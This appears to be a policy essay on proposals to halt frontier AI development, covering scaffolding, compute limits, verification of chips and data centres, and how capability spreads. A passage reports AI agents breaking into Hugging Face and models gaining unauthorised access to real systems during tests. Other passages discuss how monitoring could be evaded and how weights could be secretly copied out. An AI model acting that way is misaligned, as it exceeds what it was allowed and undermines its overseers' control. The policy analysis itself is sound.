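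There are experimental and theoretical reasons to expect a lot from scaffolds. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained a small model on records of what the same kind of model had done inside a scaffold. The trained model did significantly worse on its own than the original did with the scaffold. They then proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a scaffold can solve a class of problems that a network of fixed depth cannot solve in a single pass. A standard example is tracing whether a route exists through a large network of roads, where each step is trivial but something has to keep track of the steps. In such cases, part of the system's ability is in ordinary code, which a limit on training would not restrict.

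Run-time compute can also substitute for training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a simple model of the trade-off in which halving training compute and doubling run-time compute leaves performance unchanged. The returns probably diminish, but a developer who had reached a training limit could still improve performance by spending more on run-time compute.

### A model trained below the limit

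Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano shows how far these gains can go. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model has 31.6 billion weights but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, and Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token:

6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The run came to about half of MIRI's limit, so inspectors could have approved it. Nvidia's first finished version scored 3.5 per cent on the medium-difficulty problems in one edition of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made up of problems from programming contests.

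A few months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained the same base model further, first with worked examples and then with rewards for correct answers. Its score on the same problems rose to 27.6 per cent. When they let the model write and run Python programs as it worked, the score rose to 36.8 per cent, with no change to the weights.

For mathematical proofs, the model used a scaffold and a great deal of run-time compute. It wrote up to 128 proofs for each problem, checked each proof up to 64 times, and then rewrote the most promising ones. Its score on a set of advanced olympiad problems rose from 40.7 after the first round to 53.4 after the fifth. With a similar method, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result that only much larger systems had achieved before.

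MIRI's draft would have stopped some of this. Its limit on further training wouldn't have helped much, because Yang and colleagues would have reached 10^23 FLOP only after training on more than five trillion extra tokens, which is a fifth of what the base model was trained on and far more than such training normally uses. But their training method was new, so it would probably have counted as prohibited research. It is less clear that the draft would have stopped them from giving the model Python or telling it to check its own proofs, because the kinds of research it lists concern training and chips. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for running models, but many ordinary programmers write scaffolds as part of their jobs.

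Larger models from DeepSeek and OpenAI generated many of the worked examples used to train the model. Both were trained above MIRI's limit, but the halt would also have left them available, because anyone can download their weights.

Further training can be cheap. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker, a model with only 1.5 billion weights, whose developers spent about $7,800 and 3,900 chip-hours on this stage. It scored 74.4 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, while DeepSeek-R1, a model more than four hundred times its size, scored 70.0. The chips were H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so at realistic speeds the training took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold for reporting to MIRI's inspectors. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep undeclared in one cluster, would have finished the training in about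 ten days.

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger successor with 3 billion weights scored 94.3 on the 2026 contest, and 97.1 with extra compute at run time. It matched some of the leading models on contest mathematics but trailed larger ones on tests of scientific knowledge. Xu and colleagues suspect that reasoning compresses well into a small model, while broad knowledge needs more weights. Nvidia's model had similar weaknesses, scoring 21.1 on a test of practical command-line work, against 40.5 for a rival of about the same size.

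Training compute therefore still matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared many models and found that the best performance developers could reach after further training rose steadily with the compute used to train the original model. Extra compute at run time can also stop helping. In the experiments of *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents trained other models, and agents with more compute to think got better results on easy tests. On the hardest mathematics test, 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could have been luck. The agents mostly refined their initial strategy and didn't find a better one.

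On this evidence, clever scaffolding is unlikely to turn a small model into a superintelligence. But the same techniques work on frontier models, which start from a much higher level. A training limit would greatly slow their progress without stopping it.

### Choosing a line without knowing where the danger is

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows which abilities would be enough for a catastrophe either, so any compute limit rests on guesses about both.

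If the limit is too high, a developer could obey it and still build something that nobody can control, perhaps with no chance to correct the mistake. If it is too low, people lose harmless systems and developers have more reason to cheat. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, adds that a pause can come too early. Alignment research is probably most productive on models just short of the dangerous level, because those models are close to the ones that worry researchers. A pause well before that point uses up time when it is least useful to them.

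felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Its main tool would be a cap on all the compute that a company uses for research and development. The final training run accounts for only about a tenth of this, and companies use much of the rest for experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on the total would slow these discoveries without requiring an official to decide which ideas are dangerous, which is an advantage over MIRI's research ban. But the plan depends on people knowing roughly how close they are to the danger, and felipecalerof admits that they probably won't know, even when they are very close.

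Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from this. Scher and colleagues would stop all work that advances the frontier. This rule is crude, but people often follow crude rules when they don't know where the danger begins. Doctors advise pregnant women to drink no alcohol, although nobody has established the smallest amount that does harm. The advice is almost certainly too strict for some women, but it works without an exact threshold.

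Governments wouldn't have to know where the danger begins, only that it begins above their limit. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 without a catastrophe, which is fairly good evidence that a limit at that level was safe with the methods of the time. A law could also forbid training runs above a certain size without defining superintelligence, which answers much of Antoine Guilmain's objection to a moratorium on something that nobody can define.

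The reply is weaker for scaffolds and run-time compute, because a rule broad enough to cover every way of getting more capability from a model would also cover ordinary uses, such as an accountant connecting a chatbot to a spreadsheet. The reply also assumes that existing models are not already dangerous.

### The systems that already exist

A halt that began today would leave many capable agents at work, along with every model whose weights people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that governments couldn't feasibly stop people from using these, and would only try to prevent large modifications.

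In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that the company searched the records of other recent tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its own closed environment. Models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set up the environment, but had not compromised anything outside it. The company has since added a program that blocks such attempts and alerts a person.

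Both incidents needed only finished models with tools and internet access, all of which would remain legal under MIRI's draft. A halt would still help, because engineers could learn the faults of a fixed set of models instead of facing a more capable set every few months. People have also been able to contain the damage so far. But a halt would keep this risk at roughly its present level rather than remove it.

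AI that helps build better AI is a harder problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence just by running. They warned that if developers trained models that could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran them. Amodei's account of the past summer suggests that such automation is already happening to some extent. A halt starting now would probably have to forbid certain uses of models already on the market, such as inventing better training methods. Inspectors would then need to know what the models in a data centre were working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than finding out whether the chips were training a new model.

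## Checking that others have stopped

Verification is checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and better ways of doing it can make agreements possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping the United States and the Soviet Union agree in 1987 to give up a whole class of them. To verify a halt in AI development, the parties would have to find out where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is still doing forbidden research.

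### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate to check that they comply. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto action there.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years founded Biopreparat, which looked from outside like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it.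 Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviets couldn't check on the Americans either. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the American programme was continuing in secret. Without inspectors, cheating was fairly safe, and a country that had stopped had no good way to prove it.

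Even inspectors might not have been enough, because they would have had to distinguish weapons work from vaccine work. Inspectors at a working AI data centre would have a similar problem.

### Following the chips

AI is easier to police than germs in one respect, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily, although China is building its own. Taiwan's disputed status needn't prevent inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors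 into its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement with the United States.

The simplest rule would be to make no more AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates 35 possible measures by whether the technology for them is ready. Verifiably closing a chip factory got the highest rating, because rivals could check for themselves, using satellite pictures and electricity use, whether it was still working. Keeping the factories open under inspection got a middle rating, because it would take significant effort to set up.

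Stopping production would do nothing about the chips that companies already have. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking for the largest sites and using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

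Governments could find out much more than Epoch AI can. They could require owners to register their chips, compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, and question the technicians who build and maintain data centres. They could also send inspectors, who can recognise a data centre from the inside without any new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as an established method and inspection by remote video as a relatively established one. It also suggests asking buyers, at short notice, to send chips back, which would show that they still had them. That method is new, but governments could test it while enforcing export controls, before any treaty depended on it.

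Under MIRI's draft agreement, monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day for those above 1,000, and by the hundredth day for those above 100. For clusters of between 16 and 100, it would take up to two years. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's main text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16.

The draft also allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, although no country has ever used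 the procedure. A veto would look suspicious, and a rival might treat it as an admission, but the rival would still have no proof.

### Hidden data centres

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Data centres of that size have cooling plants that look unusually large for the building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 has no distinctive features.

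Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to spot, but many factories draw that much too. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting any site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. This would be practical for hundreds or even thousands of sites, but not for the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power as 100 chips.

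These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say their 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of public research and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more. A single site with all the million or so missing chips couldn't be hidden, because it would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

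Even the smaller sites matter. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s running at reduced precision would pass the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Ten thousand would pass it in a little over a day, and in a year they could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times the limit.

A higher limit would be easier to check. The campaigner Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, have proposed banning only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A thousand H100s would need more than 30 years to reach that limit, so inspectors would not need to find a cluster of that size. MIRI's low limit requires inspectors to find much smaller sites than the higher one would.

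Checking would get somewhat easier over time because AI chips typically last only a few years in use. A secret site that received no new chips would gradually run out of working ones. Finding existing chips would be hardest at the start of an agreement, when governments would have the least practice and the least reason to trust one another.

### Switched off, or running as allowed

Once inspectors have found a data centre, the surest way to prevent training there is to turn the chips off. Confirming that they are off takes guards, seals, cameras and an electricity meter. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable fallback when other methods leave doubts, because an operator can cut the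 power to a whole facility from one point.

Secret training is much harder to detect in a data centre that is still running than in one that is supposed to be off. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts when it is busy. If it were supposed to be off, inspectors would notice a thousand chips training a model, because they would add about one megawatt to a reading near zero. But if the other 99,000 chips were serving customers, that megawatt would be only 1 per cent of the total and could look like an ordinary rise in demand. Those thousand chips could break the draft's limit in 12 days, so inspectors of a working data centre would have to account for nearly everything its chips did.

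One approach is to classify computing jobs by outward signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. But the operators of those data centres weren't trying to fool the classifiers, and nobody has systematically tested them against operators who were. Even without deception, a 5 per cent error rate would be far too high for a site with 100,000 chips.

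Another method is to make large-scale training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which takes very fast connections. Running a finished model works with much slower connections, since its inputs and outputs are mostly text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve customers, but the groups couldn't easily train a large model together. This is probably the most promising of the simpler methods, because inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's code. It would stop working if researchers found efficient ways to train over slow connections, and Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution,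 that they will.

Inspectors could also ask operators to keep a log of every job, then rerun some of them and see whether the results matched. If the confirmed jobs used up nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. The difficulty is that the logs would contain trade secrets, private conversations and perhaps military plans. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this:

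1. As the data centre works, security features in the chips or devices on the network cables produce a short code for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but nobody can later substitute different data without the mismatch showing.
2. The operator sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Programs there check that the data match the codes and that the jobs obeyed the rules. Only the verdict comes out.

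*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a method for the first of these steps, recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. The method supplies raw evidence, and other methods are needed to judge whether the activity was legal. It also doesn't address undeclared chips.

Finally, chips could enforce limits on their own use. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of tiny circuits spread across a chip would count down an allowance of operations and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. Another design puts a separate guard processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that shows or resists tampering. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's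 own software.

| Method | State of readiness | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning chips off under guard | Existing equipment | Little beyond hiring and training inspectors |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart | No firm estimate |
| Classifying jobs by outward signs | Works with cooperative operators | Unknown for dishonest ones |
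| Recording devices on network cables | Proposed designs | Perhaps several months of focused work on the devices, according to Harack and colleagues, and longer to install them widely |
| Guard processor added to existing chips | Proposed designs | Under two years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | No working prototype, according to Ansari | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |

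These lead times begin only once someone starts the work. Scher and Thiergart gave their estimate of under two years in November 2024, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed both of these self-policing designs among the methods that lack a working prototype. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about installation. They think engineers could fit security devices to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

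Chips with built-in meters have a political problem too. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to trust that an American meter counts accurately, and Chinese customers that it does nothing else. Devices outside the chip can be much simpler, so both sides could examine them or even make them together.

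Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent ways of checking, three based on hardware and three on people, and expect the hardware methods to be open to cheating until research advances substantially. Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic and see no technological hurdle to monitoring at the data-centre level. The views probably differ because Harack and Baker both want checks that would catch a determined government without exposing its secrets, a much harder task than installing a monitor.

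### Watching the researchers

A halt would also have to stop research that makes training more efficient, and this research is much harder to detect. Scher, who also helped write MIRI's draft, cites an earlier study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and the draft would let people keep up to sixteen H100s without reporting them.

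But ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so researchers need big clusters both to test their ideas and to use them. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the training code run on monitored chips and look for methods that were unknown before the halt. A secret group could still invent a method, but it couldn't use it in the world's largest data centres without showing it to an inspector.

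The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If frontier research became illegal, most of these people would presumably obey the law, and many would lose their funding. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

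Scher puts most weight on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find those who carried on in secret, and neither requires an invention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they may interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The CIA and the National Security Agency use lie detectors on all their staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening, so they would add little at present.

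Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. Tens of thousands of people worked on Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. Better rewards and safer channels might have led someone to come forward sooner. But a secret AI project could employ far fewer people, and it might need much less than 14 years.

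Former frontier research companies would be easier to watch because inspectors would know where they were. Scher proposes having AI systems read these companies' code for signs of forbidden work and pass only suspicious cases to a person. Full-time inspectors could also work inside the companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power station since 1978. Researchers in neighbouring fields might have to register their plans and get their results cleared before publishing. The automated checks still need development, partly because inspectors would have to be sure that the AI reviewer received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

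AI systems that do research themselves would make all of this harder. Monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people, and companies already screen conversations for forbidden uses such as making biological weapons. They could easily screen for AI research too, but it would be hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything. Copies of a capable model running on hidden chips would be an even harder problem. Once AI can do most of the research, a secret project needs hardly any people, so there are few who might expose it or defect. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for this reason.

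### Crude checks for a crude halt

Scher and Thiergart, who favour international agreements, write that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied need years of research and development before they can be used. Ansari found that the methods most useful for treaties were also the least mature. If so, a halt requires new technical knowledge as well as diplomacy.

Supporters can answer that simple checks are enough for a blanket halt. If no factory makes AI chips and every known data centre is shut down, inspectors don't have to tell one kind of computation from another. Scher and Thiergart make the related point that physical access can often substitute for technology. An inspector who may enter a building at any time needs fewer sophisticated devices than one who has to judge from another continent. In other fields too, a total ban is easier to police than a limit. Once the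 1987 missile treaty had taken full effect, a single missile of the banned class was proof of a violation, so inspectors didn't have to count them.

This answer is convincing for the chips that inspectors know about. It also suggests that governments could sensibly start with the chips off and turn them back on as better methods became available. The unfinished research would then delay the return of AI services rather than the halt. Switching chips off is already the fallback in MIRI's draft.

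However, turning off known chips doesn't reveal hidden ones, or what a dozen researchers are doing with a few machines. Most supporters also describe a halt that leaves chips running, as Bourgon did when he told Canadian legislators that the world could keep its chatbots. Harack and colleagues estimate that reliable checks for that kind of halt are about five years of serious work away. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors stationed in the data centres, which could fill part of the gap, but nobody has tried this against a government determined to cheat.

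Checks don't have to be perfect. Ansari recommends the standard nuclear inspectors use, under which a government may be able to break a seal but not without leaving a trace. How much certainty is enough depends on how quickly a cheat could build something dangerous and what the others could do about it in time.

Waiting could make checking harder. Ansari warns that chip-making may spread to more companies and countries in about the time engineers would need to develop and install the hardest methods. Barnett and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips soon, because every shipment adds to the task.

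### Surveillance and state secrets

The other serious objection is that some of these checks would be bad to live under. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in their organisations. Scher's list adds monitoring software on work devices, sting operations, and secure offices where phones are banned. Scher and colleagues also raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could easily use such powers against scientists it disliked for other reasons, and Scher warns of political repression and harm to legitimate research.

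Restrictions on ideas also raise unsettled legal questions. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this secrecy rule was constitutional. Similar restrictions on AI research would cover much more work, because thousands of people already do such research openly at universities and companies.

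Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and spy on one another. It is fair to weigh monitoring against the risk of such concentrated power, but that risk depends on superintelligence being close and controllable, and MIRI doubts that it could be controlled. Even if monitoring prevented a dictatorship built on AI, it could still lead to a secret police for computer scientists. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this danger, which is a good reason to rely on them first.

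Governments also have secrets to protect. Armies and intelligence agencies run their own data centres, and few would let a rival's inspectors examine the work done there. Scher and colleagues propose fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at these sites. Governments may not agree to anything stricter, but this puts the weakest checks where they would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive sites, so that inspectors could see the chips without seeing the sites. Inspection is simpler here too if the chips are off, because an idle data centre has no computations to spy on.

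To limit the intrusion, Baker and colleagues would monitor only large operations, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for months. They would also require several parties to approve any use of monitoring equipment to shut chips down. MIRI's draft cannot include the first safeguard because it covers clusters as small as seventeen chips. It would therefore apply to many university laboratories and small companies that have never trained anything near the frontier.

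## How capability spreads and gets cheaper during a halt

MIRI's draft covers such small clusters partly because algorithmic progress keeps making them more useful. A limit that puts dangerous models out of reach in its first year may therefore fail to do so in its fifth.

A short formula gives the timing. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every H months. Suppose also that a government runs a covert project with a fraction f of the compute that went into the best model before the halt. The project can't match that model at first, but it can once the requirement has halved log2(1/f) times, which takes

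T = H × log2(1/f) months

If H is 8 months, a project with 10 per cent of the compute must wait about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, before it can start its training run. A project with 1 per cent must wait about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. Taking away nine tenths of a covert project's chips therefore delays it by about 27 months, however many it had at the start.

Legal training runs benefit in the same way. After five years at this rate, a developer who stayed within the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have taken about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

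### How fast methods improve

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Carlsmith uses it to judge how long restraint could last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates between six and eight months, one based on a guess by Amodei.

Other recent estimates show faster progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, Ho guesses that training efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold a year makes H about 3.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly improvement of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that needed the least training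 compute to reach each level of capability, and gets a halving time of two months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | H, in months | Months to parity with 10% of the compute | Months to parity with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 2.8 times (the 2024 estimate) | 8 | 27 | 53 |
| 6 times | 4.6 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 3.6 | 12 | 24 |
| 60 times | 2 | 7 | 14 |

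The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and few models have the same capability. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain if extrapolated over a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) got gains of sixfold, tenfold and twentyfold a year from three ways of analysing its data. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but still thinks it supports a gain of several times a year. If a government expected the compute needed for a given capability to halve every eight months and it halved every 3.6, the government would have less than half the time it had planned for.

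### Why the pace would change

All these rates come from years when thousands of researchers worked legally with growing budgets. A halt would take most of that away, along with the big clusters researchers now use to test their ideas. Scher guessed that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its old level. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, a halving time of 3.6 months would become 36 months, and a project with 10 per cent of the old compute would need ten years to catch up instead of one. Progress might slow less, since a covert project would start with every published method and could put its best people on the most promising ideas.

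A secret project would also need data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain and thinks most of it came from better training data. Companies pay heavily for that data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. A secret project couldn't easily hire an industry of that size, though it could have existing models write much of its data.

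Some methods help large projects much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If that is right, much of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from applying a couple of ideas in ever larger training runs, and this kind of progress would end when the runs stopped growing. But none of the paper's experiments went above 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

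Automated research could have the opposite effect. Scher and Thiergart expect AI to take over work on algorithms relatively early, because it is mostly ordinary research and engineering. Economists and forecasters often model the effect with a single number, the returns to research. If doubling all the research effort so far would more than double training efficiency, each improvement in the AI researchers leads to a bigger one, and progress accelerates. If it would less than double efficiency, the improvements get smaller and progress slows. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

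Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back, but gives a roughly 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. At that pace, a project with 1 per cent of the old compute would reach parity in under five months. Phil Trammell's July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, gives another reason to doubt such a fast gain, which is that even millions of virtual researchers have to divide up their work and combine the results. A shortage of compute would probably hold back a covert project more than a large company, because the project would need the same few chips to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas.

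### How far behind the followers are

The lag of today's followers offers a rough check on these figures. It is easiest to measure for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each such model with the first closed model on the market to score as well on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

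The gap is wider in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models' hacking and security skills for Epoch AI in October 2026. That summer, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months on its own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

These lags are much shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports an estimate that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a much more speculative one that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as much. With a tenth of the compute, a follower should be 12 months behind if methods improve tenfold a year, and 27 months behind at the 2024 rate. R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's count. DeepSeek may have progressed unusually fast that year, and reasoning models like these brought an especially large jump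 in efficiency. But the formula also leaves out that followers can learn from the leader.

### Copying, distillation and theft

Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to reproduce it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding system, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Researchers also spread ideas when they change jobs and talk to one another.

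In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. The results depend a lot on the size of the new model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the new model scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9.

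Distilling a model doesn't take many of its answers. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distilling its Claude models, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold if the new model is to be good at everything. Distillation also doesn't explain every follower's success. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert argues that it contributed little to Kimi K3, and that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, did well mainly by working on its own data, algorithms and training tasks.

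Stolen weights could spread capability during a halt even if methods didn't improve. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and training leaves copies and intermediate versions on many machines. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of a few chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a developer could secretly copy its own weights out of a secure site, and that nobody knows how to prove to a foreign government that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier to stop anyone from training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

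### What a halt cuts off

A halt would stop the supply of better models to copy. Moonshot AI could still distil or imitate the last models that American companies built before the halt, but distillation alone wouldn't take it past them. Followers would probably catch up with those models and then have to make the next advance themselves. That may be hard, because the companies with the most compute, chiefly OpenAI and Google, made many of the biggest discoveries, including modern language models and reasoning models. Lambert's account of Kimi K3 is a reason not to count on this slowdown too much, since a company that mostly does its own work loses less when the leader stops.

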